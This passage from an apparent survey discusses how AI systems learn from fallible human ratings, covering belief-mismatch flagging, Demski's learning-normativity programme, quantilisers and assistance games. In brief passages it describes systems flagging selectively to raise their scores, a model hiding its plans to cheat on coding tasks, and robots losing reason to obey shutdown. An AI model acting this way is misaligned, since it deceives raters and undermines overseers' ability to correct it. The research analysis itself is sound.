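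The second kind of reporter would make flagging useless. The procedure needs one estimate of what the rater believes and another of what is true. If both are predictions of the rater's belief, they will always match, and the system will never flag the bridge, even if its internal activity contains the correct risk.

Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in 2024, though there has been progress in simpler settings. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best method closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The result on harder questions is encouraging because developers would have to train such classifiers on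 easy cases and rely on them for hard ones. But the researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers, while a rating system may fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

### A learner that corrects its teacher

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) ran the closest experiment to belief-mismatch flagging in *What Do You Think I Think?*. People taught a simulated learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as diamonds in one and ovals in the other. Teachers tend to keep showing typical examples and forget to show the cards that would rule out other rules. They may then think the learner knows more than it does.

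The learner keeps several models of the teacher, gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's choices, and uses them to estimate what the teacher thinks the learner has learned. When this estimate differs enough from what the learner has actually learned, the learner tells the teacher. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to learn a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about the cards' fill.

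Thirty people each taught this learner and two others that could also make two statements at a time but didn't model the teacher's beliefs. After a two-statement message, people chose more informative cards if the message came from the learner that modelled their beliefs. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they didn't finish significantly faster or feel more confident in the learner.

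The study shows that a system can detect a mistaken belief during a task and help people act better by pointing it out. The case was easy, though, because the teachers were wrong about what the learner knew, which the learner could report directly. A disagreement between a rater and a system about a bridge would be harder to resolve, since both could be wrong.

### When the system is wrong

If the bridge really has a failure risk of 1 in 10,000, the flag could lead the rater to lower a correct score. The rater can at least object to a flag, whereas extrapolation would change the score automatically. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly let the person dispute the robot's model instead of accepting the explanation.

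*RENEW* shows how such objections could improve the system by using judgements of physical realism to repair a world model. It fits the world model to comparisons of predicted movements with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the logarithm of each movement's probability in place of its score. Each comparison makes the movement judged more realistic more probable relative to the other. Most comparisons come from situations where the predictions of several versions of the world model differ. In mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the starting points at random raised it to 93.2%.

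When its models disagree, a flagging system could likewise request evidence from the rater before offering a correction. It shouldn't withhold a flag just because its estimate is uncertain. If its estimate for the bridge has only a 30% chance of being right, and the rater is right otherwise, the expected error in the score is still 0.3 × 4.95, or about 1.5 points.

However, the comparisons in *RENEW* came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people, and the method is meant for obvious errors. Most people can tell that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but they can't tell by looking whether a bridge's risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The models might also agree because they all learned the same mistake. A dispute over the bridge's risk needs a third source, such as a stress test or an independent engineer.

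### When the two lack shared concepts

The rater may think of a bridge as sturdy or flimsy, while the system's estimate depends on how thousands of small vibrations combine, so the system can't simply replace one of the rater's beliefs with its own. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both models use the same planning language, though they recognise that a real person's model may take a different form.

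The system can still describe consequences that the rater understands. A rater doesn't need to follow the vibration analysis to know what it means for one bridge in 100 to collapse. Engineers could check the analysis, and the rater could decide how much the risk matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes belief models that could help by expressing the rater's concepts in terms of the system's.

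This reply is weaker when the consequences are also unfamiliar. If a system designs a new kind of financial market, the rater may have no opinion about its most important effects. The rater then has no false belief to correct, and the developer can learn little about those effects from the original rating. Withholding the rating is reasonable, but a developer who does this often will have few ratings for the most unusual outputs.

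### When a flag is a form of persuasion

The bridge flag lowers the system's own score by about 5 points. A system trained on the final ratings would therefore learn not to show it, but would still flag false beliefs that made its scores too low.

Even if every flag is true, a system can mislead by choosing which false beliefs to flag. If half of the raters' false beliefs raise its score by 2 points and the other half lower it by 2, correcting them all leaves the average unchanged, but correcting only those that lower the score raises the average for the affected ratings by 1 point. Chakraborti and colleagues require explanations to agree with the robot's own model so that it can't deceive people with explanations its model contradicts, but this requirement would not prevent selective flagging.

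*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model after which the robot's best plan also looks best to the person. This usual aim of model reconciliation is reasonable if the plan really is best, but it could encourage a system with a bad plan to search for the few true facts that would make the plan look good. Flagging should aim to give raters accurate beliefs, whether or not those beliefs make them approve.

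A developer can reduce the incentive by using a separate model to flag ratings and training it on cases with known answers. Its reward would depend on whether it finds the false beliefs that affect ratings, including those that make scores too high, and never on the rater's new score. The developer could also compare how often flags raise and lower scores. A large imbalance would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't prove manipulation, since raters might really be too harsh. A rival system could look for ratings that the first one should have flagged.

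Even an accurate flag can sway the rater through its wording. Current AI systems are more persuasive than most people, so a flag should give the rater evidence to check and as little argument as possible.

### When there are too many flags

Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings are wrong because the rater holds a false belief. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms. If raters change their rating every time they see a flag, they will correct 40 ratings but make 95 new mistakes, raising the number of wrong ratings from 50 to 105. If they ignore every flag, nothing improves. Flagging helps only if raters can tell good flags from bad ones, which becomes harder as they get tired.

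Flags may be ignored, as drug safety alerts often are in medicine. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Some of the alerts were unimportant, so overriding them could be right, but a doctor who gets used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

Callaghan and colleagues limited their learner's messages to avoid overloading teachers, but they didn't measure whether people grew tired of the corrections. One of these messages went to a simulated teacher that had none of the biases they were looking for, so false alarms can occur even in very simple tasks.

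Keeping flags short would help. In a later study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had people explain a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 people who weren't asked to be brief mostly pointed out every difference between the maps. Most explanations from another 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, gave only the differences needed to justify the route. The shortest explanation may not be the most useful, though. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations can be equally short, and that people find some more valuable than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

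The system could also rank flags by how much each would change the rating, multiplied by the chance that the system is right, and show only the top few. When many ratings rest on the same false belief, one correction could replace hundreds of flags. For example, a developer could tell all the raters once that rinsing doesn't sterilise a baby's bottle, then ask them to rate the affected answers again. This works best for common mistakes, so a limit on flags will still leave some rare ones uncorrected, and the system's estimates will determine which ones raters aren't told about.

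## Treating feedback as fallible evidence

A rater who changes a score after seeing a flag can be wrong both times, because the flag may be mistaken. Every remedy so far ultimately relies on something being right, such as the corrected rating, a prediction of the rater's considered judgement or a model of the rater's beliefs. A more thorough approach treats ratings, corrections and the rules for interpreting them as fallible evidence, any of which the system can reassess.

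People already treat their own ratings as fallible evidence when they learn a new fact and call an earlier rating a mistake. They also sometimes contradict themselves when they judge the same pair of answers twice. If ratings define what is good, there is no reason to count one verdict more than the other. These arguments are weaker for matters of taste, since someone can enjoy a poem on Monday and dislike it on Thursday without being wrong on either day.

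A rating is evidence only when combined with a rule for interpreting it, such as the Boltzmann-rational choice formula, and that rule can also be wrong. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point in the discussion of his forum post *Recursive Quantilizers II*. A system that relies on the Boltzmann formula must ultimately treat the most common choice as the best one, so it will misjudge situations where people usually make mistakes. Another rule would fail in other situations, and a system that can't revise its rule can't learn about those failures. This is a good reason to allow revision, though it doesn't prove that every fixed rule would cause harm.

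### Learning without a gold standard

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski set out a research programme on how a system could learn what it should do when no source of information is fully reliable. His main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. Most children still learn to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, and some end up writing better than their teachers.

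The programme requires a system to accept uncertain feedback. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that an answer is correct, while the system's other evidence gives it a 25% chance. A method called a Jeffrey update sets the system's probability to 90%. Another, called virtual evidence, treats the rater's statement as evidence with a strength of 9 to 1, which raises the system's odds from 1:3 to 9:3, or 75%. Either method lets later evidence overrule the rater, but virtual evidence doesn't require the rater to know what the final probability should be.

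Feedback also has to be reinterpretable, meaning that the system can revise its interpretation of an earlier rating. People who call something weird may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. A system might also find that a rater's judgements get worse just before lunch.

### When a rater was tired

Suppose a system is learning whether a rater wants short or thorough answers, starting from even odds. It assumes the rater picks the kind they want 80% of the time, so each choice changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the morning, the rater chooses the thorough answer in all three comparisons, which favours thorough answers by 4³ = 64 to 1. Late that night, the rater chooses the short answer in five of six comparisons, which favours short answers by 4⁵/4 = 256 to 1. Together, the nine choices favour short answers by 4 to 1.

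A week later, the rater says of the late batch, "I was tired when I rated those." This remark changes the conclusion drawn from the same nine choices.

| Interpretation of the late ratings | Combined odds |
|---|---|
| As reliable as the others | 4 to 1 for short answers |
| Random, because the rater was tired | 64 to 1 for thorough answers |
| Less reliable, matching the rater's wishes 60% of the time | 13 to 1 for thorough answers |
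| 90% likely to be random, otherwise reliable | 44 to 1 for thorough answers |

In the last row, the remark itself is fallible, since the rater may have been alert and may regret the choices for some other reason. "Those" might also refer to all nine ratings, and then the odds would return to even. Or the late ratings might accurately record what the rater wants late at night. Asking the rater more questions could distinguish these interpretations, and the answers might lead the system to discount other late ratings that nobody has mentioned.

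An ordinary reward model cannot use the remark. A developer would have to delete or reweight the late comparisons by hand, which would mean permanently choosing one row of the table.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Ratings of answers can't correct every mistake. Suppose a system adopts the hypothesis that a good answer is whatever the rater will approve of. Every rating fits this hypothesis, including those the system obtains by manipulation, so ratings can't correct it. Demski therefore wants people to be able to reject a way of reasoning directly. He calls this process-level feedback.

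When a trainer rejects a hypothesis, the learner should treat the rejection as evidence against similar hypotheses too. Suppose a learner gives a 40% probability to "please the rater", 20% to a near-copy of it and 40% to "help the rater". If the trainer rules out only the first, ordinary Bayesian updating shares its probability among the others, and the near-copy rises to 0.2/0.6, or 33%. *Learning Normativity* adds that the part of the system that learns from such rejections must itself be open to them, because it could have the same fault. People would also need much better tools for seeing how a system reasons.

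In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simple form of process feedback, training a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. When the model chose among many attempted solutions, it picked a correct one for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final results. But this method treats the step labels as ground truth, and it covers only reasoning that the system writes down. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the plans and continued to cheat.

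### The regress objection

If every rule for interpreting feedback needs another rule to check it, a system seems to need infinitely many rules before it can learn anything. In the tired rater's case, one rule is that late ratings are unreliable. A second covers when to believe raters who call themselves tired, a third covers how to learn the second, and so on.

Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, answers that any program has to start with some rule, but that rule can still be criticized. A system can examine each of its rules using everything else it currently believes, much as people use reasoning to find faults in how they reason. It also doesn't have to learn each level separately. A preference for simple explanations and a warning against manipulation are useful at every level, so feedback about a few levels can inform the rest. Teaching can stop once the system is about as uncertain about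 how to interpret people as people are themselves.

The commenter Bunthut objects that a formal system must contain some assumptions that it can't revise. Demski compares these assumptions to computer hardware, which is fixed but can run almost any program. This is a good answer to the claim that learning could never begin, but it doesn't show that learning will end somewhere good. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the programme in the style of academic peer review, point out that systems which examine their own rules may reach different conclusions depending on where they start. They also doubt the language example, because a news report and a novel follow different norms and neither is closer to a single ideal of English.

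### Recursive quantilisation

Demski's proposed design builds on quantilisers, which limit how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser takes a set of candidates that are probably safe, ranks them by a scoring rule and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than always picking the highest-scoring one. If a fraction c of the candidates would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most c/q. With c = 1 in 10,000 and q = 1%, that chance is at most 1%.

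In recursive quantilisation, the candidates are question-answering systems that can also propose a rule for scoring other systems and a new set of safe candidates. People supply the first scoring rule and the first set. After the first selection, the procedure draws two of the selected systems at random, takes a scoring rule from one and a set of candidates from the other, and selects again. It repeats this until another round makes no difference.

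The first scoring rule takes people's feedback literally, so they always have some control over the result. Later rules can interpret the feedback more intelligently. In the example, the first rule might count all nine ratings and ignore the remark about tiredness, while a later rule might use the remark to discount the late batch.

Demski identifies serious problems with the design. The limit on risk loosens with each round. If every round keeps the top half, the limit doubles each time, so an initial risk of 1 in 10,000 could reach about 10% after ten rounds, and after fourteen there is no limit at all. One badly chosen scoring rule can also corrupt all later rounds. In a practical version, a partly trained system might stop listening to people on matters where it is sure they are wrong. *Recursive Quantilizers II* suggests repairs but expresses doubt that quantilisers are the right starting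 point. Nobody seems to have built a working version.

In the discussion of that post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah favours a more modest plan. Developers would use an interpretation rule that is good enough for current systems, watch for failures and replace it when it stops working. Outside a list of approved situations, the system would fall back on a safe policy. Shah also points out that a crude rule can produce a sophisticated system. For example, a language model trained with the Boltzmann formula might still learn to interpret instructions sensibly. His plan is much easier to carry out, but it depends on developers noticing a failure while they can still correct it. Demski worries that even a system only slightly more capable than any human could influence people in ways they don't notice.

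### Assistance games

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more precise way to build in uncertainty. In an assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and learns from what the person does. The person can also act to teach the robot, for example by showing it an unusually clear case.

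Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks and the person always answers correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, for an expected value of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a similar choice in 2017 and showed that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has a reason to let the person switch it off.

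That reason depends on how reliable the person is. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, asking has an expected value of

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

This is greater than 2 only when e is below 40%. A robot that thinks the person is less reliable than that will act without asking. It may be right to, but if it has underestimated the person, it has given up the check that could have corrected it.

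Researchers have built assistants of this kind for restricted tasks. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it the design. The task had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a house. Participants had a specific house to build, so it was reasonable to assume they knew the goal. That assumption is less realistic for a rater whose preferences are circular or who has never thought about the question.

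### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Uncertainty helps only if the system's hypotheses include something close to the truth. Suppose the rater in the earlier example actually cares about accuracy, not length, and always chooses the accurate answer. In 100 comparisons, that is the short answer 60 times and the thorough one 40 times. A system that considers only "wants short" and "wants thorough" will end up with odds of 4⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, in favour of "wants short". Both hypotheses are false, but with odds this extreme the system has almost no reason to ask the rater anything else.

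Adding the hypothesis that length doesn't matter would help, because it predicts the rater's choices about 4,700 times as well as "wants short" does. The system would then infer that length was the wrong thing to ask about, but not that the rater cares about accuracy. In 2018, Carey described the same problem in assistance games, where a robot with the wrong set of possible reward functions may have no reason to obey a command to shut down.

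A wrong error model causes a similar problem. If none of the system's hypotheses allows for tiredness, the rater's remark can't change how the system interprets the late batch. But a developer can't fix this by including every possible pattern of error, because the ratings could then fit any reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows. The system's hypotheses must include the truth, and it also needs assumptions strong enough to rule out absurd alternatives. Demski hopes that people can supply such assumptions gradually, through feedback at several levels, but he has no reliable method for doing this.

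Developers can represent some uncertainty in ordinary RLHF by training several reward models and distrusting outputs that the models score very differently. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that cautious use of such a group greatly reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that using a group reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors but didn't eliminate it, because the models often made the same mistakes.

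### Whether there is a fixed reward to find

Assistance games assume that a correct reward function exists, even if the system never identifies it. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. One argument is that what people value depends on the situation. Leaving a party early is usually acceptable, but perhaps not if the party is for your sister, who is getting married the next day. This alone doesn't rule out a fixed reward function, because the function could take the whole situation into account. A stronger version of the argument has to show that no fact determines which function is correct.

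In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms argue that when people's interests conflict, no fact determines how much one person has at stake compared with another. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last biscuit. Alice thinks she has twice as much at stake as Bob, Bob thinks she has half as much as he does, and neither can prove the other wrong. In Narens and Skyrms's model, the two adjust their estimates until they agree. If Bob adjusts more, they might agree that Alice's stake is 1.5 times Bob's, and she gets the biscuit. If Alice adjusts more, they might settle on 0.8, and Bob gets it. The outcome is a convention that could have been different. A convention that suits two people can still harm others, as when both agree to rob a bank.

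A developer who averages two raters' scores makes a similar comparison, because averaging assumes that one point means the same to both. If Narens and Skyrms are right, more data could not confirm this assumption, so the developer is setting a convention and should be able to defend it to the raters.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) deals with values that change over one person's life. He recommends giving weight to the values of past, present and future selves. Future selves count for more if they share more of the present self's outlook, and past selves count for more if they made sacrifices for their goals. Recall the pupil who rates mathematics lessons at −1 beforehand and 3 afterwards. If the later self has weight w, the lessons are worth

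−(1 − w) + 3w = 4w − 1

The lessons are worthwhile if w, the weight given to the later pupil, is above 25%. The smoker's ratings were also −1 and 3, so approving the lessons and rejecting the cigarettes requires giving the later pupil more weight than the later smoker. Pettigrew's approach makes this judgement about weights explicit, but it can't be derived from the ratings.

If no fixed reward exists, it is less clear what ratings are evidence of. Demski describes human values as a process of revision in which anything can change, including what counts as a legitimate revision. Ratings would then be evidence of what people would accept through that process. Some ratings could still be wrong, because a rater would later disown ratings given while tired, even without having a complete reward function in mind.

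### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role rather than preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A pupil may prefer a tutoring system that writes the whole essay, while teachers, parents and pupils might agree that a tutor should explain and ask questions. If the pupil gave such a tutor a low rating, it would be useful evidence about frustration or poor teaching, but it wouldn't show that the tutor should have written the essay.

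This approach explains why raters don't have the final say on everything, without requiring a prediction of what a wiser pupil would want. But it moves some of the disagreement to the negotiation, where someone has to decide who takes part and a powerful group can establish an unfair norm. People also have to judge whether a particular hint explains too much, and they can make all the same mistakes there as in ordinary ratings.

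Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried something similar in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. It performed about as well as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in one set of tests. The participants voted on general rules for a chatbot rather than negotiating norms for a particular role. Although the public had more influence on the standard, the model still learned it through a single score, which came from a preference model fitted to an AI system's choices between answers based on the principles.

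### People as the only source of information

Whatever target a developer chooses, people remain the only source of information about what people value. Some researchers who study human oversight of AI conclude that developers should make human judgement more accurate through expert advice, deliberation and help from AI systems. One critic doubts that this can succeed, because people's conclusions depend on semi-arbitrary things such as what they happen to have read. The critic would rather have a system learn a notion of human values that allows for people's inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable system could predict what a committee would decide without the committee having to meet.

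The researchers reply that checking whether the prediction is accurate requires asking people. Values also change, and a system might behave differently after the checks end. This is a strong objection to any plan that removes people altogether, but it doesn't mean that people's answers are ground truth. Even when witnesses are the only source of information about an accident, a court can conclude that some of them are mistaken.

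A training team's response to the nine ratings would depend on which view it held. A team that treated the problem as an assistance game would have the system ask the question most likely to change its behaviour, perhaps whether the rater wanted something other than a particular length. A team following Demski's programme would keep the remark about tiredness, test several interpretations and let people correct how the system chose between them. A team concerned with norms would also ask whether this rater should decide the length, for example if the short answers left out warnings about a medicine.

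All of these responses require more information than a list of chosen and rejected outputs. The team would need to record when each rater answered, how long they took, what they could see and anything they said about their choices. Without those records, the team couldn't tell which six ratings the tired rater meant.
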